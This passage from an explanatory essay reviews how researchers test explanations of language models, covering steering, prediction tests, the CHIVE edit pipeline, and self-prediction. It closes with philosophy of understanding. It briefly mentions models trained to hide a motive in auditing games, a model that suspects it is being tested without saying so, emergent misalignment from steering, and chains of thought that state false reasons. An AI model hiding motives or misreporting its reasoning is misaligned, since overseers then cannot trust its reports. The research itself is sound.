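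Wu and colleagues acknowledged in the *AxBench* paper that the labels were also part of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labeled features using question-and-answer forum posts that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature with the tag whose posts it was most reliably active on, and kept the best 50 matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, a standard form of additional training, but still fell short of prompting. Leaving out the step that selected features for their effect on the output made only a modest difference, so labels based on what activates a feature also predicted its effect fairly well.

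### What steering shows about a label

Comparing steering with prompting measures how well each controls the model, not whether a feature's label is true. Suppose the database had labeled a feature "baseball" when it represents cricket. A prompt asking for baseball would still score well, because it doesn't use the feature, while steering with the feature would produce cricket and fail. Steering is still the better test of the label, because its failure would reveal the error. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, but they similarly argue that it can confirm that a label is more than an accident of the texts used to choose it.

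Steering does provide some evidence of this kind, because an arbitrary direction usually has little effect. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls behavior by rotating activations within a plane, and planes made from two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

But successful steering doesn't show that the label is correct. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that infinitely many directions can have equivalent effects on behavior. If the later layers ignore some direction, adding it to a steering vector changes the vector without changing the output. So successful steering can't identify one direction as the model's own representation of baseball. The model may not use the direction at all without steering, as with the unused pathway in the patching experiments. Both limits also apply to the steering experiments with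 edited NLA descriptions.

A label can also be too narrow. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) derived a vector from a model trained to write insecure code and found that steering with it produced harmful answers on many unrelated topics. An experimenter who tested that vector only on programming could reasonably label it "writes insecure code".

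A failed steering test is also ambiguous, because steering can fail even if the label is right. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works more reliably when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in much the same direction as their average. If they point in many directions, the model may represent the behavior in a way that no single vector captures.

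A better test of a label would use prompts for which rival labels imply different results. Suppose steering with a feature labeled "baseball" makes a model mention baseball in answers about American summers. That result also fits the labels "team sports" and "American pastimes". An experimenter could steer with the same feature while asking about weekends in an English village. If the model writes about cricket, "team sports" becomes more likely, and if it still writes about baseball, the original label gains support.

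## Predicting the original model from the explanation

Steering tests a feature's label by changing the model. Researchers can also test the label without touching the model, because anyone who knows that a feature represents baseball should be able to predict which sentences will activate it. The score in such a prediction test is how much the explanation improves an observer's forecasts:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

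The comparison matters because a capable observer can often predict a model's answers well without an explanation. If a chatbot gets 90% of a set of arithmetic problems right, an observer who solves the problems correctly will predict about 90% of its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this comparison. It trains one model to predict another's outputs with explanations in its input, and scores the explanations by how much better that model predicts than one trained without them.

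### Forecasting and imitating

The small model Qwen3-8B can be very bad at predicting its own behavior, even though nothing could imitate it better than Qwen3-8B itself. Karvonen and colleagues showed it verdicts it had given on personal disputes after the user voiced an opinion, and asked whether removing the opinion would change the verdict. It predicted a change almost every time, but the verdict changed in only half of the cases.

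An observer can also predict behavior it wouldn't produce. Claude Opus 4.8 can predict many of Gemma's coding mistakes, which it presumably wouldn't make. The Qwen model that kept interrupting its paranoid act to recommend professional help might still have predicted how the version trained to be paranoid would answer the questionnaire.

### People as observers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped 32 trained undergraduates predict the decisions of two classifiers. One judged film reviews, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants studied 16 of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 decisions with explanations and made their predictions again. In a second version of the test, they saw a decision and predicted whether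 an edit to the input would change it.

As in Pruthi and colleagues' test with crowdworkers, the classifier was wrong about half of the test inputs. Participants also had to make a prediction for every input. If they had been allowed to skip some, an explanation that covered only a few cases could have looked good.

Most of the five explanation methods made no clear difference. For film reviews, accuracy started at 62.7% and changed by between −1.9 and +3.8 points. For the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points from a baseline of 70.7%. A method that compares each input with a similar known case improved predictions about edited inputs by 9.5 points. Only these two of the twenty comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could also have missed modest benefits.

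Participants' ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them guess the model's output on edited inputs. An explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated, but it did not clearly improve their accuracy.

### Predicting when a neuron is active

There are too many neurons to interpret by hand, so researchers turned to automated methods (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied the prediction test to single neurons. They gave GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, and it wrote a short description of the neuron, such as "days of the week". From the description alone, GPT-4 then predicted how active the neuron would be at each token of a text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual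 activity.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They wrote new sentences containing words that fit each description, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active for 64% of the words that fit its description, and only 50% of the words that activated it fit the description. The "days of the week" neuron was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher original scores did no better on these tests.

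The original score misses such errors because it uses only ten excerpts, five where the neuron is most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the test will miss the mistake about 199 times out of 200. A prediction test should therefore include inputs for which a wrong description would lead to a wrong prediction.

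Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as described. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with the one it has for a different year should change the answer. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles described. They suspect that single neurons are the wrong unit to describe, because a model may spread a concept such as a year over many of them.

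### Predicting answers to related questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its answers to related questions. When asked if it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it was not. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it was misleading about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

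This form of the prediction test is called counterfactual simulatability. A model writes related questions, and people decide what answer the explanation implies for each, leaving out questions for which it implies none. The main score is

precision = correct forecasts / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

A second score, generality, measures how varied those questions are. "Humans do not eat meat" has implications for more kinds of question than "Muslims do not eat pork", so an explanation can't score highly on both measures just by being narrow.

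Chen and colleagues found that explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. Precision was unrelated to how factually correct and coherent people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make them more useful for predicting its behavior. As a check, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it justify the wrong answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test detects very bad explanations.

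The 80% is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people would have done without the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds this comparison, using both people and models as observers.

Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4's forecasts agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another, which was only moderately. Later studies have often used models as observers because they are much cheaper than people.

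### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

Most of these tests use quiz questions or planted hints, which cover a narrow range of behavior. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds unexpected behavior in ordinary chatbot conversations and looks for its causes by experiment. It has four steps:

1. The source system answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
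2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior in the answers and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. An Opus agent tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the source system answers another 30 times, and a different model counts how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline discards weakly supported ones.

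The example of the random-number function came from this pipeline. Renaming the parameters almost eliminated the mistake, and the agent also tried edits that tested other explanations. Gemma still made the mistake 93% of the time when it saw the function on its own, so the surrounding code wasn't responsible. Adding a comment that stated what each parameter does reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%. The two names also had to occur together, because Gemma answered correctly about 93% of the time when the researchers kept max and renamed min "offset".

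Karvonen and colleagues score observers against the measured effects of the edits rather than the agent's explanations, since many of those explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that an edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if the change was 15 points or less, and they discard cases in between.

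By this rule, the claim about renaming the parameters is true because the rate changed by 83 points, while a claim that removing the surrounding code would matter is false because the rate changed by only about 6. Such false claims are plausible because the agent thought the edits were worth trying. The researchers also removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once or the effect didn't recur, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

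### No gain over reading the transcript

Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In separate runs, it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; an NLA; or a sparse autoencoder, which listed the most active features at a token and a label for each.

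The table shows the results for Opus and two other observers. The score is the chance that an observer gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Observer | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
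| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any observer's forecasts, and two tools made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either. The researchers varied how much the observer could look up and had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings overnight, but still found no gain.

The tools did change individual forecasts. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus was forecasting whether Gemma would change its recommendation if told that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't. Opus therefore lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25, which moved its forecast in the right direction.

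In another case, Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from another tool's default settings. The NLA's descriptions were full of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Overall, the NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%.

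The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Less direct clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could work out from the transcript.

Karvonen and colleagues point out most of the study's limits. They didn't allow steering or patching, because an observer who can intervene is running the experiment rather than predicting its result. Some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so the best possible score is unknown. All three tools read activations, so methods that examine weights or trace circuits might do better.

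Anyone with access to the model could also have found the causes of these behaviors by editing the prompt. Developers need interpretability tools most when no such check is available, for example to learn whether a model suspected that it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier cases a bad sign for the harder ones. That seems reasonable, but a tool could be bad at tracing the effect of a parameter name and still be good at detecting suspicion.

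### Why the tools helped in auditing games

The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide something and an auditor tries to find it. For example, an auditor found Haiku 3.5's hidden motive far more often with an NLA than without one.

Karvonen and colleagues think the difference comes from how the model acquired the behavior. Narrow training can make a concept active even when nothing in the conversation is related to it. An auditor trying to find a secret word can therefore look for concepts that don't appear in the prompt. But the cause of Gemma's coding mistake was already in the prompt. The observer needed to know that the parameter names mattered, and the tools rarely provide that kind of information.

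Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behavior, including Claude's unexpected answers in Russian and its planned rhymes. They described each behavior to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This suggests that the NLAs mainly helped by showing which plausible guess was right, whereas defenders of these tools might say their purpose is to suggest hypotheses for people to test. However, the researchers who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have influenced the wording.

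### Forecasting from a model's reasoning

Unlike a list of active concepts, a chain of thought can state a reason directly. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared chains of thought with other explanations on 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage, and some questions could not be answered from it. An observer, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to the first question and had to predict the model's exact answer to the second.

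Some explanations of the first answer were chains of thought written before it, and others were justifications written afterwards. A third kind named the sentence or word in the passage that had most influenced the answer, according to a method that alters parts of the text and measures the effect.

Hong and Roth also ran a teacher-student test. They trained a small model with or without the explanations, then tested whether its answers to the second questions matched the source system's. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added for two of the three source systems.

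| Explanation | Llama-3-8B, observer | Llama-3-8B, student | Mistral-7B, observer | Mistral-7B, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Justification written afterwards | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

Chains of thought helped the observer by far the most, while justifications written afterwards added little. The two tests' results differ most for the influential sentence, which greatly helped the observer but not the student. For Mistral, the student also gained slightly more from justifications written afterwards than from chains of thought.

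Hong and Roth attribute such disagreements to the difference between using an explanation immediately and learning something lasting from it. Some of the disagreement may have a simpler cause, which is that the published prompts show the passage to the student but not to the observer. A sentence from the passage therefore gives the observer facts it lacks, whether or not that sentence explains the model. In one example, GPT-5-mini wrongly predicted that the model would give a founding date for the Office of Eastern Medicine. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage didn't mention that office, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

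A control experiment suggests that supplying missing facts explains only part of the gain. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the influential one. But the influential sentence may also be more likely to help with the second question, since questions about the same passage often overlap. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5-mini as the observer, the influential sentence added only 3.9 points, while chains of thought still added 17.9.

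### Using one model's reasoning to forecast another

If a chain of thought mainly provides facts about the passage, it should also help an observer forecast other models' answers. Hong and Roth found that Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to forecasts of Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points to forecasts of the other two models' answers. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

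The part specific to Llama is probably smaller than those figures suggest, because they compare forecasts of different models, and explanations of any kind helped less with Mistral. A fairer comparison keeps the forecast model the same and changes whose reasoning the observer reads:

| Model whose answers the observer forecasts | With Llama's reasoning | With Mistral's reasoning | With Qwen's reasoning |
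|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

The model's own reasoning helped most in every row, but its lead averaged only about 2 points. Another model's reasoning produced about nine tenths of the gain.

A chain of thought can give the wrong reason even when it concerns the right model. Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B always picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* when asked to choose two shows for a story from a list of 14. Its reasoning included the claim that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when they moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. An observer who believed the stated reason would have expected the move to make no difference.

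### Whether a model predicts itself best

A model might have information about itself that an outside observer can't easily learn, which researchers call privileged access. To test for it, they train the model and a second model on the same data to predict the first model's behavior, then check whether the first model's predictions are more accurate.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In one task, the trained model had to predict how patching an activation would change the source system's answer. In another, it had to predict how removing a hint such as "Hint: A" would change the answer to a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often the trained model got the whole prediction right.

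| Model to predict | Task | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Patching | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen | Patching | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Llama | Removing a hint | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen | Removing a hint | 62.7% | 14.6% |

The patching results support privileged access, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Each kept its advantage even when the researchers withheld the activation from it and gave it to the other model. This counts against the possible objection that a model can just read its own activations more easily.

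The hint results are mixed, because Qwen predicted Llama's reactions to hints better than Llama did. Li and colleagues point out that each model still predicted itself better than it predicted the other, and they suggest that Llama has some privileged access but is too weak at the task for it to show.

In a third task, models described what activates Llama's internal features. Llama did better than both Qwen and Llama-3.1-70B, a model almost nine times its size. But the larger model improved greatly when the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations, and it then did about as well as the small model on held-out features. Much of the advantage in this task may therefore come from having activations in a familiar format.

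Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on tens of thousands of claims from CHIVE to predict how edits would affect their own behavior. Training greatly improved Qwen3-8B's forecasts about the personal disputes, although none of the training data were about such opinions. The trained model predicted a changed verdict in 82% of cases where removing the user's opinion did change it, and in 9% of cases where it did not. The rates for Opus 4.8, which had no special training, were 67% and 12%.

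This improvement doesn't require privileged access, because the model could have learned about its own behavior from the examples, as an outsider would. To check, the researchers trained both Qwen and Llama on the same claims about Qwen, and then did the same with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who used almost the same pair of models. Privileged access may be fragile. Or, because the behavior was so varied, both models may have needed all the training data to learn the source system's general habits, and any private knowledge might only have helped with more training.

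Training models to write explanations of their behavior was less successful than training them to answer yes or no. The explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits, but strong observers predicted worse with them than with the transcript alone. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behavior, and many of these claims were wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had found that models' explanations of themselves helped observers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this was because that paper studied simpler decisions based on tables of data.

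Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a different kind of evidence for self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how removing a cue, such as a hint, would change its answers. The training labels described the model's original behavior, and a penalty discouraged changes to that behavior. The behavior still changed somewhat, so some labels became outdated. On new questions where the old and new behavior differed, the model's predictions matched the new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgments of personal disputes, and 63% for refusals of requests.

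A model that had only memorized facts about its earlier behavior would have favored the old answers, as the model trained without the penalty did. With the penalty, the effect persisted even when all the labels described Llama's behavior instead of Qwen's, though the predictions became less accurate. Guo and colleagues also patched activations at many places in the model trained with the penalty. Patches that changed its answer tended to change its prediction in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty.

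The model may be forecasting by imitating itself. To predict the effect of removing a hint, it could work out its answer with and without the hint and compare the two. This would keep its predictions up to date without separate knowledge of how it makes decisions. The method would be harder to use for a long answer, such as Gemma's explanation of the code, because the model would have to work out much of the alternative answer first. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue, so it is unclear whether the effect extends to such cases.

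## What a passed test can be due to, and what it says about understanding

A model can forecast its own answers correctly by imitating itself, even if it has no explanation of how it makes decisions. Similarly, a recipient in a transfer test can reproduce the source system's behavior for reasons unrelated to whether the explanation is accurate. Researchers can check for the most common reasons by adding comparisons to the experiment. But even a recipient that passes every check may not have understood anything, and philosophers disagree about what understanding requires.

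### Comparing with no explanation and with the wrong one

The recipient might have behaved the same way without the explanation, so the formula for the gap closed subtracts the recipient's default score. But an explanation also lengthens the prompt and brings up a topic, and any text on that topic might have had the same effect. Experimenters can test for this by shuffling the explanations, so that the recipient gets one written for a different source system.

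Suppose a chatbot ends 90% of its answers with a question to the user, and researchers explain this by saying that it tries to keep the conversation going. The shuffled explanation, taken from a study of another chatbot, is that the chatbot writes like a friendly tutor.

| System | Answers that end with a question |
|---|---|
| Source system | 90% |
| Recipient without an explanation | 20% |
| Recipient with the right explanation | 80% |
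| Recipient with the shuffled explanation | 65% |

Measured from the recipient's default, the explanation closes most of the gap:

(80 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 86%

Measured from the score with the shuffled explanation, it closes less:

(80 − 65) / (90 − 65) = 60%

Even the lower figure makes the result look better than it is. The right explanation raised the rate by 60 points and the shuffled one raised it by 45, so three quarters of the effect did not depend on having the right explanation. The second calculation obscures this because it divides the 15-point difference by only the 25 points that the shuffled explanation left over. The resulting 60% is also less certain. With 100 answers in each condition, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the 60% could be anything from about 10% to more than 100%. Researchers can avoid misleading readers by publishing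 all four rates.

The original explanation could still be true even though the recipient scored high with the shuffled one. Friendly tutors ask a lot of questions too, so both explanations could be accurate. But the experiment gives little reason to prefer the original explanation to any other that implies a chatty style.

A stricter comparison changes only one claim. The experimenters could keep the rest of the explanation as it was but write that the chatbot tries to end the conversation. If the recipient asked just as many questions, the original claim would not be responsible for the result. However, the score with a false explanation is a poor starting point for the formula, because a false explanation can move the recipient's behavior in the wrong direction. If it lowered the rate to 2%, the right explanation would seem to close 89% of the gap, more than it does without any correction.

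### When the explanation gives away the answer

A recipient may also succeed because the explanation contains the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a correction for this in prediction tests. In one of its examples, a model answered a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The answer was "exhaustion", and the model explained it with the words "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". An observer could guess the answer from that explanation without reading the question.

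Hase and colleagues call this leakage and don't consider it a fault. They estimate that about 85% of the explanations people wrote for such commonsense questions gave away the answer. For a second task, judging how two sentences are related, the figure was about 97%. Throwing out every leaking explanation would therefore remove most of the good ones.

Instead, they score the two kinds separately. An observer, which is usually a model, predicts the source system's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, it counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is then

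gain = share predicted from input and explanation − share predicted from input alone

LAS = (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations) / 2

For example, suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak (these numbers are also invented):

| Explanations | Right from input alone | Right from both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | 30 points |
| 20 non-leaking | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
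| All 100 | 68 (68%) | 90 (90%) | 22 points |

Without the adjustment, the explanations seem to help by 22 points. The LAS is (30 − 10) / 2, or 10 points, because each kind of explanation counts for half the score, however common it is. The table also shows that explanations that didn't give away the answer made the observer's predictions worse.

The adjustment changed the ranking of real explanations too. The next table shows the results for the commonsense questions. In the top row, the observer predicts people's answers from people's explanations.

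| How the explanation was produced | Observer's accuracy with explanation | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People explained their answers | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model explained every possible answer, and a second model chose between them | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A model wrote an explanation, and a second model used it to answer | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| One model answered and then explained its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| One model answered, and explained without using its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |

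The model that answered first and then explained its answer produced the highest accuracy, but its LAS was indistinguishable from zero. Its explanations apparently revealed little to the observer beyond which answer it had chosen.

The adjustment averages the leaking and non-leaking groups with equal weight, so if 97 of 100 explanations leak, the other three determine half of the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage can undo the benefit of this averaging. Deciding which explanations leak is also difficult. When three of the researchers took the observer's place for 600 examples, they could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the model had classed as non-leaking.

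Asking people to rate explanations doesn't solve the problem. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings from online workers and found that the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer. They found no clear relation between the rating and how much the explanation improved the observer's prediction.

The same check would work for transfer tests that use a chain of thought. Experimenters could give the recipient the reasoning but not the problem. If the recipient still reached the source system's answer, the reasoning would count as leaking the answer, even if they had deleted every explicit statement of it. A text that stops at "70 kg divided by 3.06" would probably fail this check.

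### Shared codes and coarse scores

An explanation can also work because the two systems share something that other readers don't. The word "lack" shortened the answers of two Google models for reasons a person wouldn't guess, and lists of numbers passed on a preference for owls mainly between copies of the same model. Hase and colleagues saw a milder effect when they compared observers. People were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, by an average of 12.8 percentage points.

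The obvious control is to give the explanation to a model from an unrelated family, or to a person. If the explanation stops working, the new recipient may just be incapable of the behavior. Experimenters can check this by giving the recipient a plain instruction written by someone who knows what the behavior is. If the instruction works and the explanation doesn't, the explanation probably depends on a shared code.

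Another control is to paraphrase the explanation, but as with NLAs, this can miss a code that consistently swaps meanings. A paraphrase can also fail simply because it left out a detail.

Shared codes are a particular risk when developers train an explainer together with its reader. Hase and colleagues trained the two together with a penalty for leakage. For one model, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.6% to 75.2%, and LAS rose slightly, though not significantly. They caution that such training may widen the difference between what models and people get from an explanation.

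Finally, the score may be too coarse to distinguish the right behavior from something similar, as when a description that called for random words closed 127% of the gap for wrong answers. Besides measuring several properties of the answers, experimenters can compare the two systems case by case. In the invented example, the source system asks a question in 90% of its answers and the recipient in 80%. If there were no connection between the conversations in which they do so, they would still match in 74% of conversations:

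0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If the recipient left out the question every time the source system did, they would match in 90% of cases. The recipient could have the same overall rate without matching this often, but then it wouldn't have learned when the source system doesn't ask. For a task with right answers, the equivalent check is whether the recipient makes the source system's mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues did with circuits.

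### Understanding as a set of abilities

If a recipient passes with all these controls in place, whether it has understood the explanation depends on what understanding is. Philosophers usually distinguish understanding from knowing a fact. A person can know that it is raining by looking outside, without knowing why. Understanding why a metal bar rusted involves seeing how the rust depends on the moisture in the air and the composition of the bar.

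According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several philosophers hold that people who grasp such connections can do things other people can't. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how a change to one part will affect the others. Alison Hills describes this as cognitive control. Someone might accept on trust that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but only dimly grasp how the two ideas are related. A person who understands the relationship can draw further conclusions from it, for example about what we owe people only slightly worse off than we are.

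Henk de Regt (2015) applies a similar idea to science. In *Scientific understanding*, he argues that understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory has to be intelligible to the scientists who use it. One sign of this is that they can see its typical consequences without an exact calculation, as when a physicist knows at once that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside.

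De Regt separates this ability from the feeling of understanding, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people are often badly wrong when they believe they understand how a helicopter gets off the ground or how pedals drive a bicycle. This is a reason to test what recipients can do with an explanation instead of asking whether they found it clear.

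An older version of the idea is that we understand what we can build. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) quotes Lord Kelvin, whose proposed test of understanding in physics was "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" The researchers who wrote the weights for curve detectors by hand met this kind of standard. But building something is good evidence of understanding only if the builders choose the parts and know what each one is for. Developers build language models, for example, without understanding most of the mechanisms that result.

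Not everyone accepts that understanding consists of abilities. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too, since a person knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have noticed a different color. Hazlett argues in *Understanding and Testimony* that the abilities associated with understanding are consequences of it. On this view, a person can predict the effects of a climate policy because they understand why the climate is changing.

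The disagreement affects how to interpret a pass. If understanding consists of a set of abilities, a recipient that has all of them understands by definition. If the abilities are consequences of understanding, they are only evidence of it, because something else might produce them.

### Whether telling can pass on understanding

Most transfer tests work by telling the recipient something. Philosophers in the debate about telling agree that it can pass on knowledge. If a reliable person says that the train arrives at 4:15, the listener then knows when it arrives. Philosophers disagree more about whether telling can also pass on understanding.

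Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a man who knows that faulty wiring burned down his house and tells his young son. The boy can repeat the explanation, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down, because he has no idea how wiring could cause a fire. Linda Zagzebski concludes that nobody can give understanding to another person directly; a good teacher can only recreate the conditions that produce it and hope that the student acquires it. Hills reaches a similar conclusion by treating understanding as an ability, since abilities are hard or impossible to pass on by telling.

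In *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd (2017) replies that the standard examples are hard cases. Some things need no special background to understand, and others are easy for a particular person because of what they already know. An electrician who heard the same sentence about the wiring would understand the fire immediately. Stephen Grimm makes a similar point about a friend who arrives late and says "traffic". The listener understands why because they already know what traffic does.

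Hazlett adds that even learning a fact from someone takes work, since the listener must interpret the words and judge whether the speaker is credible. Telling can also sometimes pass on an ability. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done meat is by comparing it with the muscle below the thumb, which gets firmer as the thumb touches each finger in turn. Someone who hears this can do it without practice. Explaining often involves more than stating that one thing caused another, since it can include analogies and the listener can ask questions.

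In both the optimists' and the pessimists' examples, the outcome depends on the listener's prior knowledge, as it did when one list of principles worked for GPT-4o but not for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Experimenters who run transfer tests therefore have to report who or what received the explanation.

Hazlett also says that learning from someone's word is special because the listener's acceptance depends on the speaker's credibility, and the listener can refer anyone who wants the evidence back to the speaker. Recipients in transfer tests are usually in the listener's position. A model that receives an explanation in its prompt follows it without seeing the experiments behind it, so its success doesn't mean it has independently checked whether the explanation is true.

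### The lookup-table machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that always behaves correctly without understanding anything. The paper is about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, but its argument applies equally well to understanding.

The machine holds typed conversations of up to an hour. There are finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in that time, so in principle a large team of programmers could list all those in which one side's contributions are sensible. They might decide what to include by imagining what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the user replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

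Block describes a machine that responds sensibly to anything because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his own ability. Much the same is true of a recipient that copies its answer from an explanation that leaks it.

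Block's argument rules out only the kind of processing that the machine uses. Block answers the objection that this is prejudice against unfamiliar kinds of mind by saying that Martians who behaved as we do could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently. The argument also allows for machines that do more than display their programmers' intelligence. If programmers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be its own.

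The transfer test has a good defense against this argument. If understanding an explanation means being able to use it on new cases, then successful use on new cases is the relevant evidence. Teachers rely on the same kind of evidence when they set problems that aren't in the textbook. Block shows that good performance doesn't guarantee understanding, but it can still be strong evidence of it.

A passed test is stronger evidence of understanding when a stored list of answers could not easily produce the same performance. Addition modulo 7 has only 49 possible questions, so a network that answers them all may well have stored a table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, roughly the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list. A recipient that handles unexpected conversations well must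 be doing something more general than looking up replies.

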